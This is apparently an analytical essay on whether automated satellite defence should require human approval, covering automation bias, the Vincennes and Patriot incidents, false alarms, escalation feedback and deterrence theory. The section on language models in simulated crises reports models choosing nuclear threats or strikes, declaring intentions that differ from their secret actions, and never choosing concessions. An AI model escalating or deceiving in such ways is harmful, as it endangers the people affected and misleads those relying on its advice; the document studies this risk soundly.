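A medical experiment shows the effect of the time limit itself more clearly. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts did half of the images under time pressure. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases it led them to abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI, and their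 errors were larger when they followed it wrongly. More experienced experts relied on it less.

Seeing the machine's answer can also make a person less useful when the machine is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 difficult questions, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. Showing people the AI's two leading answers greatly improved their accuracy when the AI was right but did not meaningfully improve it when the AI was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people worked on separate parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

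Better explanations may not solve this. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an earlier study in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether right or wrong. This casts doubt on the Sandia researchers' hope that explainable AI would lead to better decisions in orbit.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that tracks many targets at once. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the case in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He wrote that Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire, while the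 ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats.

Soon after the airliner took off, a crew member picked up a military identification signal and identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter. The operator had not adjusted the equipment to follow the airliner as it moved away, so the signal may have come from another aircraft near the airport. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification. Another crew member then reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire. Three others on watch also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

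Crowe found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the identification, but this conflicts with Crowe's statement that the system was never meant to identify types of aircraft. Aegis gave the crew accurate altitude data, but they misread it. Having people in charge therefore did not prevent the mistake, and the mistake does not fit the usual picture of people trusting a machine too much.

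Crowe nevertheless thought that Rogers had acted reasonably and doubted that the errors were decisive. The aircraft was designated "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone mentioned an F-14, and Crowe argued that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way even if no one had identified it as one. If so, the default category did much to determine the outcome. Software that labelled every unexplained approach to a satellite as hostile could have a similar influence on an operator.

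The Pentagon disciplined nobody. It planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe also recommended a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had repeated the false report in his first public account, which described the airliner as diving.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

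During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British fighter and an American one, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, an American fighter bombed a Patriot radar after the system mistakenly tracked the aircraft, as Fox News reported.

The Patriot missile system can run in automatic or semi-automatic mode. Its crews see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. Human approval did not necessarily save a misclassified aircraft. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists an American fighter as misclassified and its pilot as killed "upon approval to fire".

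The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated all three incidents. SpaceNews reported that the panel blamed excessive autonomy, poor identification of aircraft and a failure to combine Patriot's radar data with that from other sensors. The panel thought operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It also called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

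Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an army briefing had already recommended running Patriot manually and avoiding "autonomous fire units", here meaning batteries that fight without a link to higher command. The British inquiry also thought that the battery's isolation had contributed, and that its crew would have been more likely to recognise the British aircraft if they had understood the wider situation.

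More manual control would not have been enough if the operators still had only the same faulty icons to go by. They also had good reason to fire quickly. According to slides from a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), two types of Iraqi missile had flight times of three to seven minutes, and failing to stop one could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. Patriot destroyed nine missiles, and the Defense Science Board called its performance a "substantial success". An officer considering retaliation for a lost satellite is in nearly the opposite position, because waiting usually does little harm and a mistake could start a war.

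### When approval means something

A person needs enough time to check the recommendation as well as read it. On the Vincennes, a few more seconds might have given someone time to compare the reported descent with the radar data. Those seconds would be of little use to an officer with no data to compare. The time required therefore depends on what there is to check and how long the check takes. If confirming the source of jamming takes an hour, a one-minute deadline for retaliation makes the approval largely a formality.

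The information has to be independent of the recommendation. A second screen showing the same software's conclusion adds nothing, while an ally's telescope or raw data from another sensor might expose an error. Officers could also record their own assessment before they see the machine's, as the West Point cadets did. This would not help if the machine had already selected the data they were shown.

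Training probably helps, though the cadet experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the kind of people who attend West Point. Officers need to know how their system fails and to practise with recommendations that are sometimes wrong. Counting how often they disagree with the system would be a poor test, since an officer who decided by coin toss could score well. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends measuring both whether people catch the machine's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone. An exercise on retaliation could mix scenarios of real attacks, solar interference and false evidence against an innocent state, and record how often officers approve a response in each case.

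Finally, the officer must be free to refuse, and a "no" button does not provide that freedom if superiors treat each refusal as a failure to follow procedure. People may also judge restraint more harshly than action. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which participants read about a drone pilot who had to choose between launching a strike that might kill a child and cancelling it at the risk of a terrorist attack. They held the human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it. An officer who expects the same treatment has a reason to approve a doubtful response. Commanders could reduce this pressure by requiring reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and by accepting "not yet" as an answer.

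## How an incident can be misread and a response can escalate

An officer who delays a strike that software recommends needs some reason to expect better evidence later. In space there often is one, because satellites fail from many causes unrelated to an enemy, and the first signs may not show the cause. But the evidence can take hours or months to arrive, and meanwhile other people or machines may be responding to the same incident.

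### What can look like an attack

In 2016 the Japanese X-ray observatory Hitomi began to spin and shed pieces. Early reports blamed a collision with debris. McKnight (2017), in *Examination of Spacecraft Anomalies Provides Insight into Complex Space Environment*, describes how the operators soon established that the satellite was spinning before it broke up. A software error had made it turn faster when it should have slowed down, until parts broke off. Engineers can seldom be certain whether an impact caused a failure, because few satellites carry sensors that would record one.

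Other failures look more violent, and a weapon could have left much the same traces. The internet satellite Starlink 35956 lost contact, dropped in altitude, vented its propellant tank and released a small number of objects, which TechSpot took as signs of a possible internal explosion. Scientific American's *SpaceX Starlink satellite suffers mysterious ‘anomaly’ in orbit* describes another Starlink satellite that appears to have blown to pieces.

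Debris and meteoroids can also cause failures that look like attacks. The European satellite Olympus spun out of control on 11 August 1993, at the peak of a meteor shower, and investigators consider an impact the probable reason. In the summer of 2017, four geostationary satellites failed unexpectedly. One of them, Indonesia's Telkom-1, began tumbling amid a cloud of fragments. Dalal, Boley and Byers, in *Space Debris and Nuclear Strategic Stability*, think small impacts may explain these failures, though nobody has proved it. The 2017 failures did not lead to a crisis, but during a confrontation they might have looked like a series of attacks.

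Solar weather can charge a satellite's surfaces until a spark damages its electronics. McKnight adds that a fast meteoroid can cause a very similar electrical surge, so even two natural causes are hard to tell apart. In April 2010 the communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands, probably after a discharge of this kind. It then drifted along the geostationary belt for months with its transmitters on, creating an unintended risk of interference with the satellites it passed.

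The intent behind a close pass can also be unclear. Ormsbee (2025) reports in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* that China's space station had to dodge Starlink satellites twice in 2021, and that a Chinese source wondered whether SpaceX was deliberately testing China's reaction. According to a threat assessment republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), companies that inspect satellites or remove debris are making the problem worse, because others could easily mistake their work for preparation for an attack.

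An attacker can also disguise an attack as an accident. In Aviation Week's *Italian General Warns Of Hybrid ASAT Threat*, Brigadier General Daniele Donati of the Italian air force warns that staged accidents, such as a fake satellite explosion, would be hard to identify as attacks. A satellite's owner therefore has to consider that it could mistake an accident for an attack or an attack for an accident.

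### How long it takes to find the cause and the culprit

Dalal and colleagues examined how the owner of a geostationary satellite could tell an impact from an attack after losing all contact with it. They excluded most weapons because warning satellites would detect a missile launch and telescopes could track an approaching satellite. They also expected lasers and jammers to be brought close to the satellite before use, which is doubtful for ground-based jammers. They therefore considered cyberattacks the hard case to distinguish from an impact.

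An impact would probably set a satellite tumbling, whereas a cyberattack might disable only the equipment the satellite needs for its mission. Tumbling is not a reliable sign of an impact, however, because an intruder might also disturb the steering. A telescope can detect tumbling from changes in brightness, but only at night. Laser ranging is quicker but needs reflectors on the satellite. Radar imaging works at any hour, but it is unclear whether armed forces use it for this purpose.

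The satellite's path is little help in identifying the cause. A 3-gram particle striking a one-tonne satellite at half a kilometre per second would shift it by about 16 metres in an hour and 385 metres in a day, while the predicted position may be wrong by a kilometre. Dalal and colleagues conclude that the owner could probably find the cause, but might need hours or days. They expect the owner to find it much sooner in low orbit, where tracking is better and a collision is more likely to break the satellite up.

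Attribution can take longer still. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that linked customers across Europe to Viasat's KA-SAT satellite. The satellite was unharmed. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States publicly blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days after the attack. Governments may have been confident well before then, since a public accusation also requires allies to agree and intelligence services to decide what they can reveal. But the invasion made Russia an obvious suspect with a clear motive, and identifying the attacker could take longer in a case without one.

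In *Updating Space Doctrine*, Cooper (2021) doubted that the United States could make a persuasive case for retaliation if a classified satellite suddenly went silent and nobody had seen a missile. Cooper, who then chaired the House subcommittee on strategic forces, asked how anyone would prove that debris was not the cause.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a system examines every anomaly and raises an alarm when it detects an attack. It catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of harmless anomalies. Whether an alarm means an attack still depends on how common attacks are:

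chance of attack given an alarm = (p × 0.99) ÷ [p × 0.99 + (1 − p) × 0.01]

Here p is the share of anomalies that are attacks. If p is 1 in 1,000, then 100,000 anomalies include 100 attacks, and the system detects 99 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms about the other 99,900 anomalies. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are about actual attacks.

If a second, independent system with the same accuracy checks each of these alarms, it confirms 98 of the 99 real ones and about 10 of the 999 false ones. An alarm that both systems raise is therefore a real attack about 91 per cent of the time.

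| Share of anomalies that are attacks | Alarms | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | One | 9 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | Two, from independent systems | 91 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | Two, if a tenth of false alarms come from a fault that both systems share | 47 per cent |
| 1 in 10 | One | 92 per cent |
| 1 in 10 | One, if the false-alarm rate rises to 10 per cent | 52 per cent |

With these invented numbers, an officer who retaliates on the first alarm in peacetime will be wrong about ten times out of eleven. Waiting for a second source reverses those odds, and if the satellite is already lost, waiting usually does little harm.

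The second source has to be independent, however. Two systems may rely on the same catalogue of orbits or the same software for identifying objects, and a solar storm can disturb many sensors at once. In the third row, only one false alarm in ten comes from a shared fault, but that is enough to keep the chance that two alarms are correct below 50 per cent. If the systems share every fault, the chance stays at 9 per cent even after the second alarm.

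During a crisis, an officer may believe that 1 anomaly in 10 is an attack. The same alarm from the same sensor then justifies 92 per cent confidence in an attack, instead of 9 per cent. The difference comes entirely from a belief about the opponent, which no sensor measures and for which there are few historical cases. Software that turns alarms into responses must contain an estimate of how likely an anomaly is to be an attack, whether explicit or not, and whoever chose that estimate has made much of the decision.

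Crises also produce more unusual satellite activity that is not an attack. *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity* (2025) used software to flag such activity by Russian satellites. The anomaly rate rose from 3.01 per cent in the six months before the 2022 invasion to 27.83 per cent in the two years after it. These anomalies were departures from routine, not false alarms of an attack, but they suggest that a warning system trained in peacetime could raise false alarms far more often in war. If its false-alarm rate rose to 10 per cent, only about half of its alarms would indicate an attack, even if 1 in 10 anomalies were an actual attack.

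Too much scepticism about warnings is also risky. Brown, Ciesielski and Chand (2023) recall in *Decision Support Systems for Critical Space Infrastructure Assets* that in early 2023 US officials did not flag as urgent an initial report about a Chinese surveillance balloon heading for American airspace. Staff who have seen many false alarms may ignore the next warning, even if it is real.

### The nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1983

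On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a massive Soviet missile strike because data from an exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars, found no launches, and judged the alarm false within minutes. By then, fighters were taking off, and the president's emergency command aircraft was taking off without him on board.

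On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later admitted that he had been far from certain. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

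In both cases human doubt was useful, and the people involved had grounds for it. The American officers had independent sensors. Petrov relied mainly on his estimate of how a real attack would look, which is the same kind of belief as p in the calculation above. His reasoning would help less in orbit, where an attack on a single satellite is quite plausible.

The two cases are weak evidence of how reliable people are. Officers who misjudged half of all such alarms would still have a one in four chance of getting both right. The record is also biased, because a mistake that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. Petrov also didn't control any missiles, so a wrong report would have gone to leaders who might have doubted it. Five years after Petrov's alarm, the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner despite having accurate altitude data.

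### How two automated systems can drive each other upward

Suppose Country A's satellite loses its signal through a fault. A's software misclassifies the loss as jamming and jams the nearest satellite of Country B. B's software correctly detects the jamming and responds in kind, which A's software counts as evidence that its first classification was right. Neither system has malfunctioned since the original error, and each country could produce a log that records its actions as responses to hostile action.

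An exchange escalates if each response is stronger than the action it answers, and dies out if each is weaker. If every response is 20 per cent stronger, the tenth is about six times as strong as the original action. If every response is 20 per cent weaker, the tenth is about 11 per cent as strong. People and machines following the same rules would escalate in the same way, but at different speeds. If people took an hour over each response, they would have ten hours to notice the pattern and telephone each other. Machines that responded every second would make ten responses in ten seconds.

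A government could program its system to respond only in proportion, but the two sides may judge proportion differently. *Escalation and Deterrence in the Second Space Age*, a report by the think tank CSIS, describes an exercise in which four teams of people played through three crises. Teams that jammed others considered the jamming mild because it was reversible. Some of the teams that were jammed considered it as threatening as permanent damage, since a service that had failed once could fail again. If each side underestimates the harm it does and overestimates the harm it suffers, two systems designed to match each other will gradually escalate.

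Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. A central futures market began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, but nobody has the authority to pause both sides of a conflict in orbit.

RAND, an American research organisation, tested the problem in a war game and published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could set how much autonomy each had. Some used these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the systems led to escalation the players had not intended. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those of de-escalation. This was an exploratory game about conventional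 conflict, so it shows that such escalation can happen but not how often.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found that a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategy in randomised crisis games held in early 2023. Players generally combined diplomatic, economic and other means. This result is compatible with RAND's, even though the two seem opposed. CSIS tested how people respond to a rival's AI, while the trouble in RAND's game came from machines acting faster than people intended. A government may behave sensibly towards an automated opponent and still lose control of its own automated forces.

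### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have also let language models make the decisions. In the largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state had to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

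The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for the model ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Sentences that stressed a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as an option increased the rate in three models.

The inconsistency matters more for a commander who wants advice. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, although only the order of the options had changed. An officer who asks a model once may get an answer that a second run would contradict. Asking again is therefore worthwhile, but two matching answers are not independent confirmation, because both come from the same model and the same description of events.

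Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play national leaders against one another in 21 nuclear crises lasting 329 turns in all. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

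Nine of Payne's games had no explicit deadline and twelve did. The median of the highest escalation level that GPT-5.2 reached was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the story, because the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios. But a model that seems restrained in an unhurried test might behave differently in a crisis.

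The simulation also included accidents. When a side chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would raise it by one to three steps. That side knew the change was accidental, but its opponent saw only the resulting action, much as the owner of a damaged satellite sees only the damage. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident raised a lower but already extreme choice.

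The rules of the simulation encouraged escalation, because the side that took the stronger action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The 95 per cent figure should therefore not be read as a forecast. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) used a simpler game in which agents repeatedly chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. In the basic version, 65 per cent of games ended in conflict. When the agents knew which round would be the last, every game did. Standard game theory predicts this result, so it is not specific to machines. Simultaneous first strikes were less common when the agents could communicate.

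Earlier studies found similar results with models that are now obsolete. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reported that all five models it tested escalated. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than 107 national security experts in a war game between the United States and China.

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such simulations should not be treated as war games, because war games exist to study human judgement and models playing one another provide data only about models. They suspect that the models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats than about backing down.

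Given their objection, these studies are relevant to space only because staff might use a language model to assess an incident or draft options for a commander. The studies show that the model's advice can depend on wording, deadlines and chance. They do not test the software that would make a satellite dodge or start jamming, which may be much simpler and follow fixed rules. That software could still escalate a conflict through the feedback described above, without any strategic reasoning.

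### Why space raises the stakes

The CSIS exercise is closer to the subject because its players were people and its crises involved satellites. Teams readily used jamming and cyberattacks but were reluctant to destroy anything in orbit. The only physical attack on satellites came in the third crisis, after one team put its anti-satellite weapons on alert. An opposing team attacked the launch sites with cruise missiles and special forces, while its ally steered two of its own dead satellites into working ones. The ally's players later admitted that they had not weighed the consequences of the debris. Most participants knew a good deal about space, and according to the report, a less expert group might have been less reluctant to attack satellites.

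A solar storm in the same crisis made natural interference hard to distinguish from jamming. One team passed off an attack as storm damage, and this misperception prevented retaliation and escalation. Triezenberg, Langeland and Downing (*Space Competition and the Dynamics of Conflict*, 2022) also found that misperception was sometimes stabilising in their computer model of rivalry in space. This happened when one side wrongly believed that an equal was weaker, or that a weaker side was an equal. In other conditions misperception made matters worse or had no clear effect, and the model was too complex for them to isolate the reasons.

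Debris can also make later incidents harder to interpret, because each satellite it disables is another failure that someone might take for an attack.

The greatest danger comes from satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Early-warning satellites, for example, can detect a nuclear strike and also help defend against conventional missiles. An enemy might disable one only to get its conventional missiles through, but the owner might think the enemy was trying to blind it before a nuclear attack. Players in the CSIS exercise also reported that they could not clearly tell an opponent's strategic satellites from its tactical ones. The United States has publicly kept open the option of responding with nuclear weapons to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems.

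An attack with Russia's suspected nuclear anti-satellite weapon would be even harder to classify, because it would be a nuclear attack that might kill nobody directly. US Space Command, allied governments and contractors worked through that scenario in a March 2026 exercise, according to Defense One's *A Russian space nuke was focus of US wargame, Space Command says* (2026).

These systems have few satellites to spare. Dalal and colleagues count between 5 and 23 satellites in each of the main American systems for nuclear warning and communication, and three in the Chinese early-warning series, which they identify with the TJS satellites. They recommend that nuclear states presume that the loss of such a satellite is an accident unless the evidence proves otherwise. This fits the odds in peacetime, but an opponent who knew of the presumption would have more reason to disguise an attack, and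 a state with three warning satellites may not feel able to wait for proof. The United States is adding hundreds of satellites in low orbit for missile tracking and communication, which would let it lose one and still see whether missiles were coming.

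## Whether requiring a person's approval weakens the threat

A government with satellites to spare can wait for evidence before it retaliates. Its opponent may expect it to keep waiting until retaliation no longer seems worthwhile, and may attack for that reason. The case for automating retaliation starts from this expectation, because nobody can decide against a response that no person has to approve.

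### The case for automation

A threat of punishment should deter an opponent when:

perceived chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation > gain from attacking

Suppose an opponent would gain 10 by destroying a satellite and lose 40 if the owner retaliated. The threat works only if the opponent thinks retaliation is more than 25 per cent likely.

Before it can retaliate, the owner must detect the attack, attribute it, decide to respond and get the order through to a weapon. If the opponent puts the chances of these four steps at 90, 80, 35 and 90 per cent, it will calculate that retaliation is about 23 per cent likely and that the attack is worth making. A machine that always decided to respond would raise the chance of retaliation to 65 per cent, and the expected punishment from 9 to 26.

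The opponent has good reasons to doubt that a person will decide to retaliate. Retaliation does not bring the satellite back, and it invites another attack, so a leader may prefer not to respond, whatever the government threatened beforehand. The opponent can encourage this by denying the attack, offering talks or threatening something worse. It can also jam the links that carry the order, or kill the people who could give it. A machine could not be persuaded to hold back, and one on board the weapon would not need the links.

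However, automation does not help with attribution. If the opponent hides its role well enough to cut the chance of attribution from 80 per cent to 30, even fully automated retaliation will follow only 24 per cent of the time, and the attack is still worthwhile for the opponent. Automation therefore adds most to the threat when an attack is easy to attribute, as a missile launch often is. In those cases a person also has the least reason to doubt the evidence.

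### Schelling on commitment and chance

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic version of this argument in the 1960s. He pointed out that one side in a conflict can gain by giving up some of its own choices. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve or crash. This fails if the other driver does not see it, and if both drivers do it, they crash.

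Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, apply this reasoning to automated nuclear weapons. Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power would probably be suicidal, so the opponent may not believe the threat. But a computer will carry out a suicidal threat unless its programmers have designed it to weigh the consequences. Leaders can also commit themselves less completely, for instance by making a threat in public, so that backing down would damage their reputation.

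Schelling had another answer for threats that nobody would carry out deliberately, which he called the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government may be unable to convince anyone that it would deliberately start a nuclear war over a lost satellite. But it can still put its forces on alert or delegate authority to junior officers, which raises the risk that a war starts without anyone choosing it. The opponent may back down because of that risk, even if it is sure the leaders don't want war.

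These two ideas support automation for different reasons. The first is that a machine reliably does what its owner threatened. The second is that the machine might make an error, which is part of what frightens the opponent. But an error would harm the owner too, and improving the machine to make errors less likely also weakens this part of the threat.

The best-known system of this kind, the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, or Perimeter, still kept a person involved. It used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. On this description, Dead Hand guarded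 against an attack that killed the leaders or cut them off, but the officer could still have refused to launch.

### What a mistake costs the side making the threat

Suppose an attack would do the defender 100 units of harm, and automated retaliation cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 5 to 3 per cent. This prevents an average of 2 units of harm a year. If the system also brings a 1 per cent yearly chance of mistaken retaliation, and such a mistake would do the defender 300 units of harm because it might start a war, it adds an average of 3 units a year, so the defender is worse off overall even though the threat has become more credible.

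These numbers are invented, and modest changes can reverse the result.

| Assumption | Saved per year | Lost per year | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| A person would also retaliate by mistake, with a yearly chance of 0.4 per cent | 2 | 1.8 | +0.2 |
| The opponent half believes in the automation, so the chance of attack falls only to 4 per cent | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| The response is brief jamming: a mistake costs 20, and the chance of attack falls only to 4.5 per cent | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |

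The second row matters because people also make mistakes, as the crew of the Vincennes did, so a fair comparison counts only the mistakes that automation adds. The last row shows why the answer may differ between reversible and irreversible retaliation. Even a weak deterrent can be worth automating if its mistakes do little harm, although the harm from mistakenly jamming an early-warning satellite could be far greater than 20.

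In the first case, the defender is neither better nor worse off if the machine makes a mistake about once in 150 years instead of once in 100. No government could establish that difference by testing. A government would have to rely on simulated attacks, which may not resemble real ones, and judge how often the machine would mistake real anomalies for attacks.

Mistakes can also weaken deterrence directly, because an opponent has less reason to hold back if it may suffer retaliation anyway. The condition for deterrence then becomes:

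(chance of retaliation after an attack − chance of retaliation without one) × cost > gain

In the earlier example, the machine retaliated after 65 per cent of attacks. If it also had a 5 per cent chance of retaliating without an attack, attacking would raise the chance of retaliation by 60 percentage points. The expected loss from attacking would be 24, well above the gain of 10. During a crisis full of anomalies, the opponent might put the chance of retaliation without an attack at 45 per cent. The expected loss from attacking would then fall to 8, less than the gain, and the opponent would do better to attack.

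### Committing to retaliate without automating

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a mathematical model of cyberattacks. The defender sees signals that may be false alarms, may miss an attack or may point to the wrong attacker. It gains by retaliating against the right party and loses by retaliating against the wrong one. The model compares a defender who decides after each signal with one who commits to a policy beforehand.

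In one of their numerical examples, a single potential attacker gets an opportunity to attack in half of all periods. An ambiguous signal is equally likely with or without an attack, while a strong signal is three times as likely after an attack as without one. The first three rows below come from the example, and the last follows from its figures.

| | Defender decides after each signal | Defender commits beforehand |
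|---|---|---|
| Retaliates after an ambiguous signal | 50 per cent of the time | Never |
| Retaliates after a strong signal | 50 per cent of the time | 75 per cent of the time |
| Periods with an attack | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Periods with mistaken retaliation | 12.5 per cent | 9.4 per cent |

Commitment halves attacks and also reduces mistakes. The defender retaliates more often on strong evidence, which deters some attacks. Because attacks are rarer, an ambiguous signal is more likely to be a false alarm, and the defender does better to ignore it. However, even the strong signal in this example is fairly unreliable, so half of the retaliation under the committed policy is mistaken.

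The benefit comes from the commitment, which does not require a machine. Baliga and colleagues suggest that armed forces could make this commitment by publishing a doctrine and penalising commanders who depart from it. *Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019), a plainer account of the analysis, recommends aggressive retaliation when attribution is clear and restraint when it is not. Automatic retaliation after every alarm would contradict the advice to show restraint when attribution is unclear.

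In the model, attackers can also hide behind one another. If one state becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more often too. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses for a cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics. If software treated a known troublemaker as the likely culprit, attackers would have a reason to try the same trick in orbit.

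Human investigators can also accuse the wrong party. In 1998 the Pentagon attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq, partly because they came through Abu Dhabi, and sent a strike team there. Three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel turned out to be responsible. Software programmed to retaliate on the first attribution would have left no time to find this out.

Baliga and colleagues also warn that pursuing too much certainty in attribution can weaken deterrence, because a defender may stop retaliating on evidence that used to be good enough. A rule requiring proof before any response would have this fault whether a person or a machine applied it.

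### Whether an opponent would believe in the machine

In a game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel puts pressure on the other driver to swerve because he can see it happen. An opponent cannot see whether software will fire a weapon in orbit without a person's approval. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that verifying an automated nuclear system would be extremely challenging, since states are unlikely to share source code in which an enemy might find a weakness. The same reasoning applies to satellites. Their owners can also change the software by radio after an inspection, so the inspection would prove little about how the satellites would behave later.

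A government also has a motive to lie. In the illustrative case, a successful bluff would save 2 a year and avoid the loss of 3, so bluffing is better than automating. An opponent who works this out will discount a claim to have automated. The opponent may also know that leaders generally want to avoid limiting their own options. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives this as a reason to doubt that states will hand over control of nuclear escalation.

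One standard way to make a threat credible is to back it with an action too expensive or risky for a bluffer to take. In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, Sterbenz and Trager ask whether using autonomous weapons can send that signal, since they are cheap and put few of their owner's people at risk. Sending an uncrewed satellite may not commit a government the way moving a crewed ship into danger does.

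Schwartz and Horowitz list several things that could make a government's claim that it has automated retaliation more believable. The government might be losing a war and have little left to lose, or its leader might be an autocrat known to distrust the army. Leaders could publicly stake their reputation on the claim, and the opponent's spies might confirm it. Schwartz and Horowitz add that the opponent need not be certain, because even a modest chance that the automated system exists may be worrying enough.

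A responsible government would want an off switch on a machine that retaliates automatically, in case it mistook a fault for an attack. But if a person can stop the machine, the opponent can still try to deter or persuade that person. Removing the switch would make the commitment firmer but leave nobody able to correct a mistake. Keeping the automation secret would be worst, because the government would bear the risk of mistakes without deterring anybody.

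### Punishment that comes late

Requiring a person's approval delays retaliation, but punishment can deter without being immediate. An opponent that sees a 50 per cent chance of losing 40 units within minutes has an expected loss of 20. If it sees an 80 per cent chance of the same loss a month later, its expected loss is 32. Time spent on attribution could therefore strengthen the threat, provided the opponent believes that the investigation will end in a decision.

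Delay does give an opponent opportunities. An opponent might blind a satellite for one night to hide an invasion, and by the time the owner had identified the culprit, a ceasefire might be under discussion. Its leaders might also care little about retaliation next month if they expect to lose the war this week. Against such an opponent, defending the satellites or having spares would probably help the owner more than threatening faster retaliation.

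Some evidence suggests that public support for retaliation does not fade as easily as the case for automation assumes. In *Responding to uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied the means, effects and covertness of hypothetical cyber and physical attacks, where covertness meant how certain attribution was and when it came. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack, and covertness affected it more than anything else they tested. In separate work, Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks make retaliation more likely but less intense.

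In a small survey by University of North Dakota researchers, 59 per cent of 173 respondents supported destroying at least one foreign satellite if an adversary destroyed an American intelligence satellite, New Space Economy reported. However, supporting retaliation in a survey is much easier than ordering it. Players in the CSIS exercise were more willing to jam satellites than to destroy them, so an opponent might reasonably expect human decision-makers to retaliate, but by reversible means.

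Nuclear planners face a harder version of the problem, because a president who waits might lose the ability to retaliate. An article in War on the Rocks raises the possibility of relieving this pressure with a delayed presidential order. The order would be meant to secure the ability to respond while leaving time to find out whether a warning was false.

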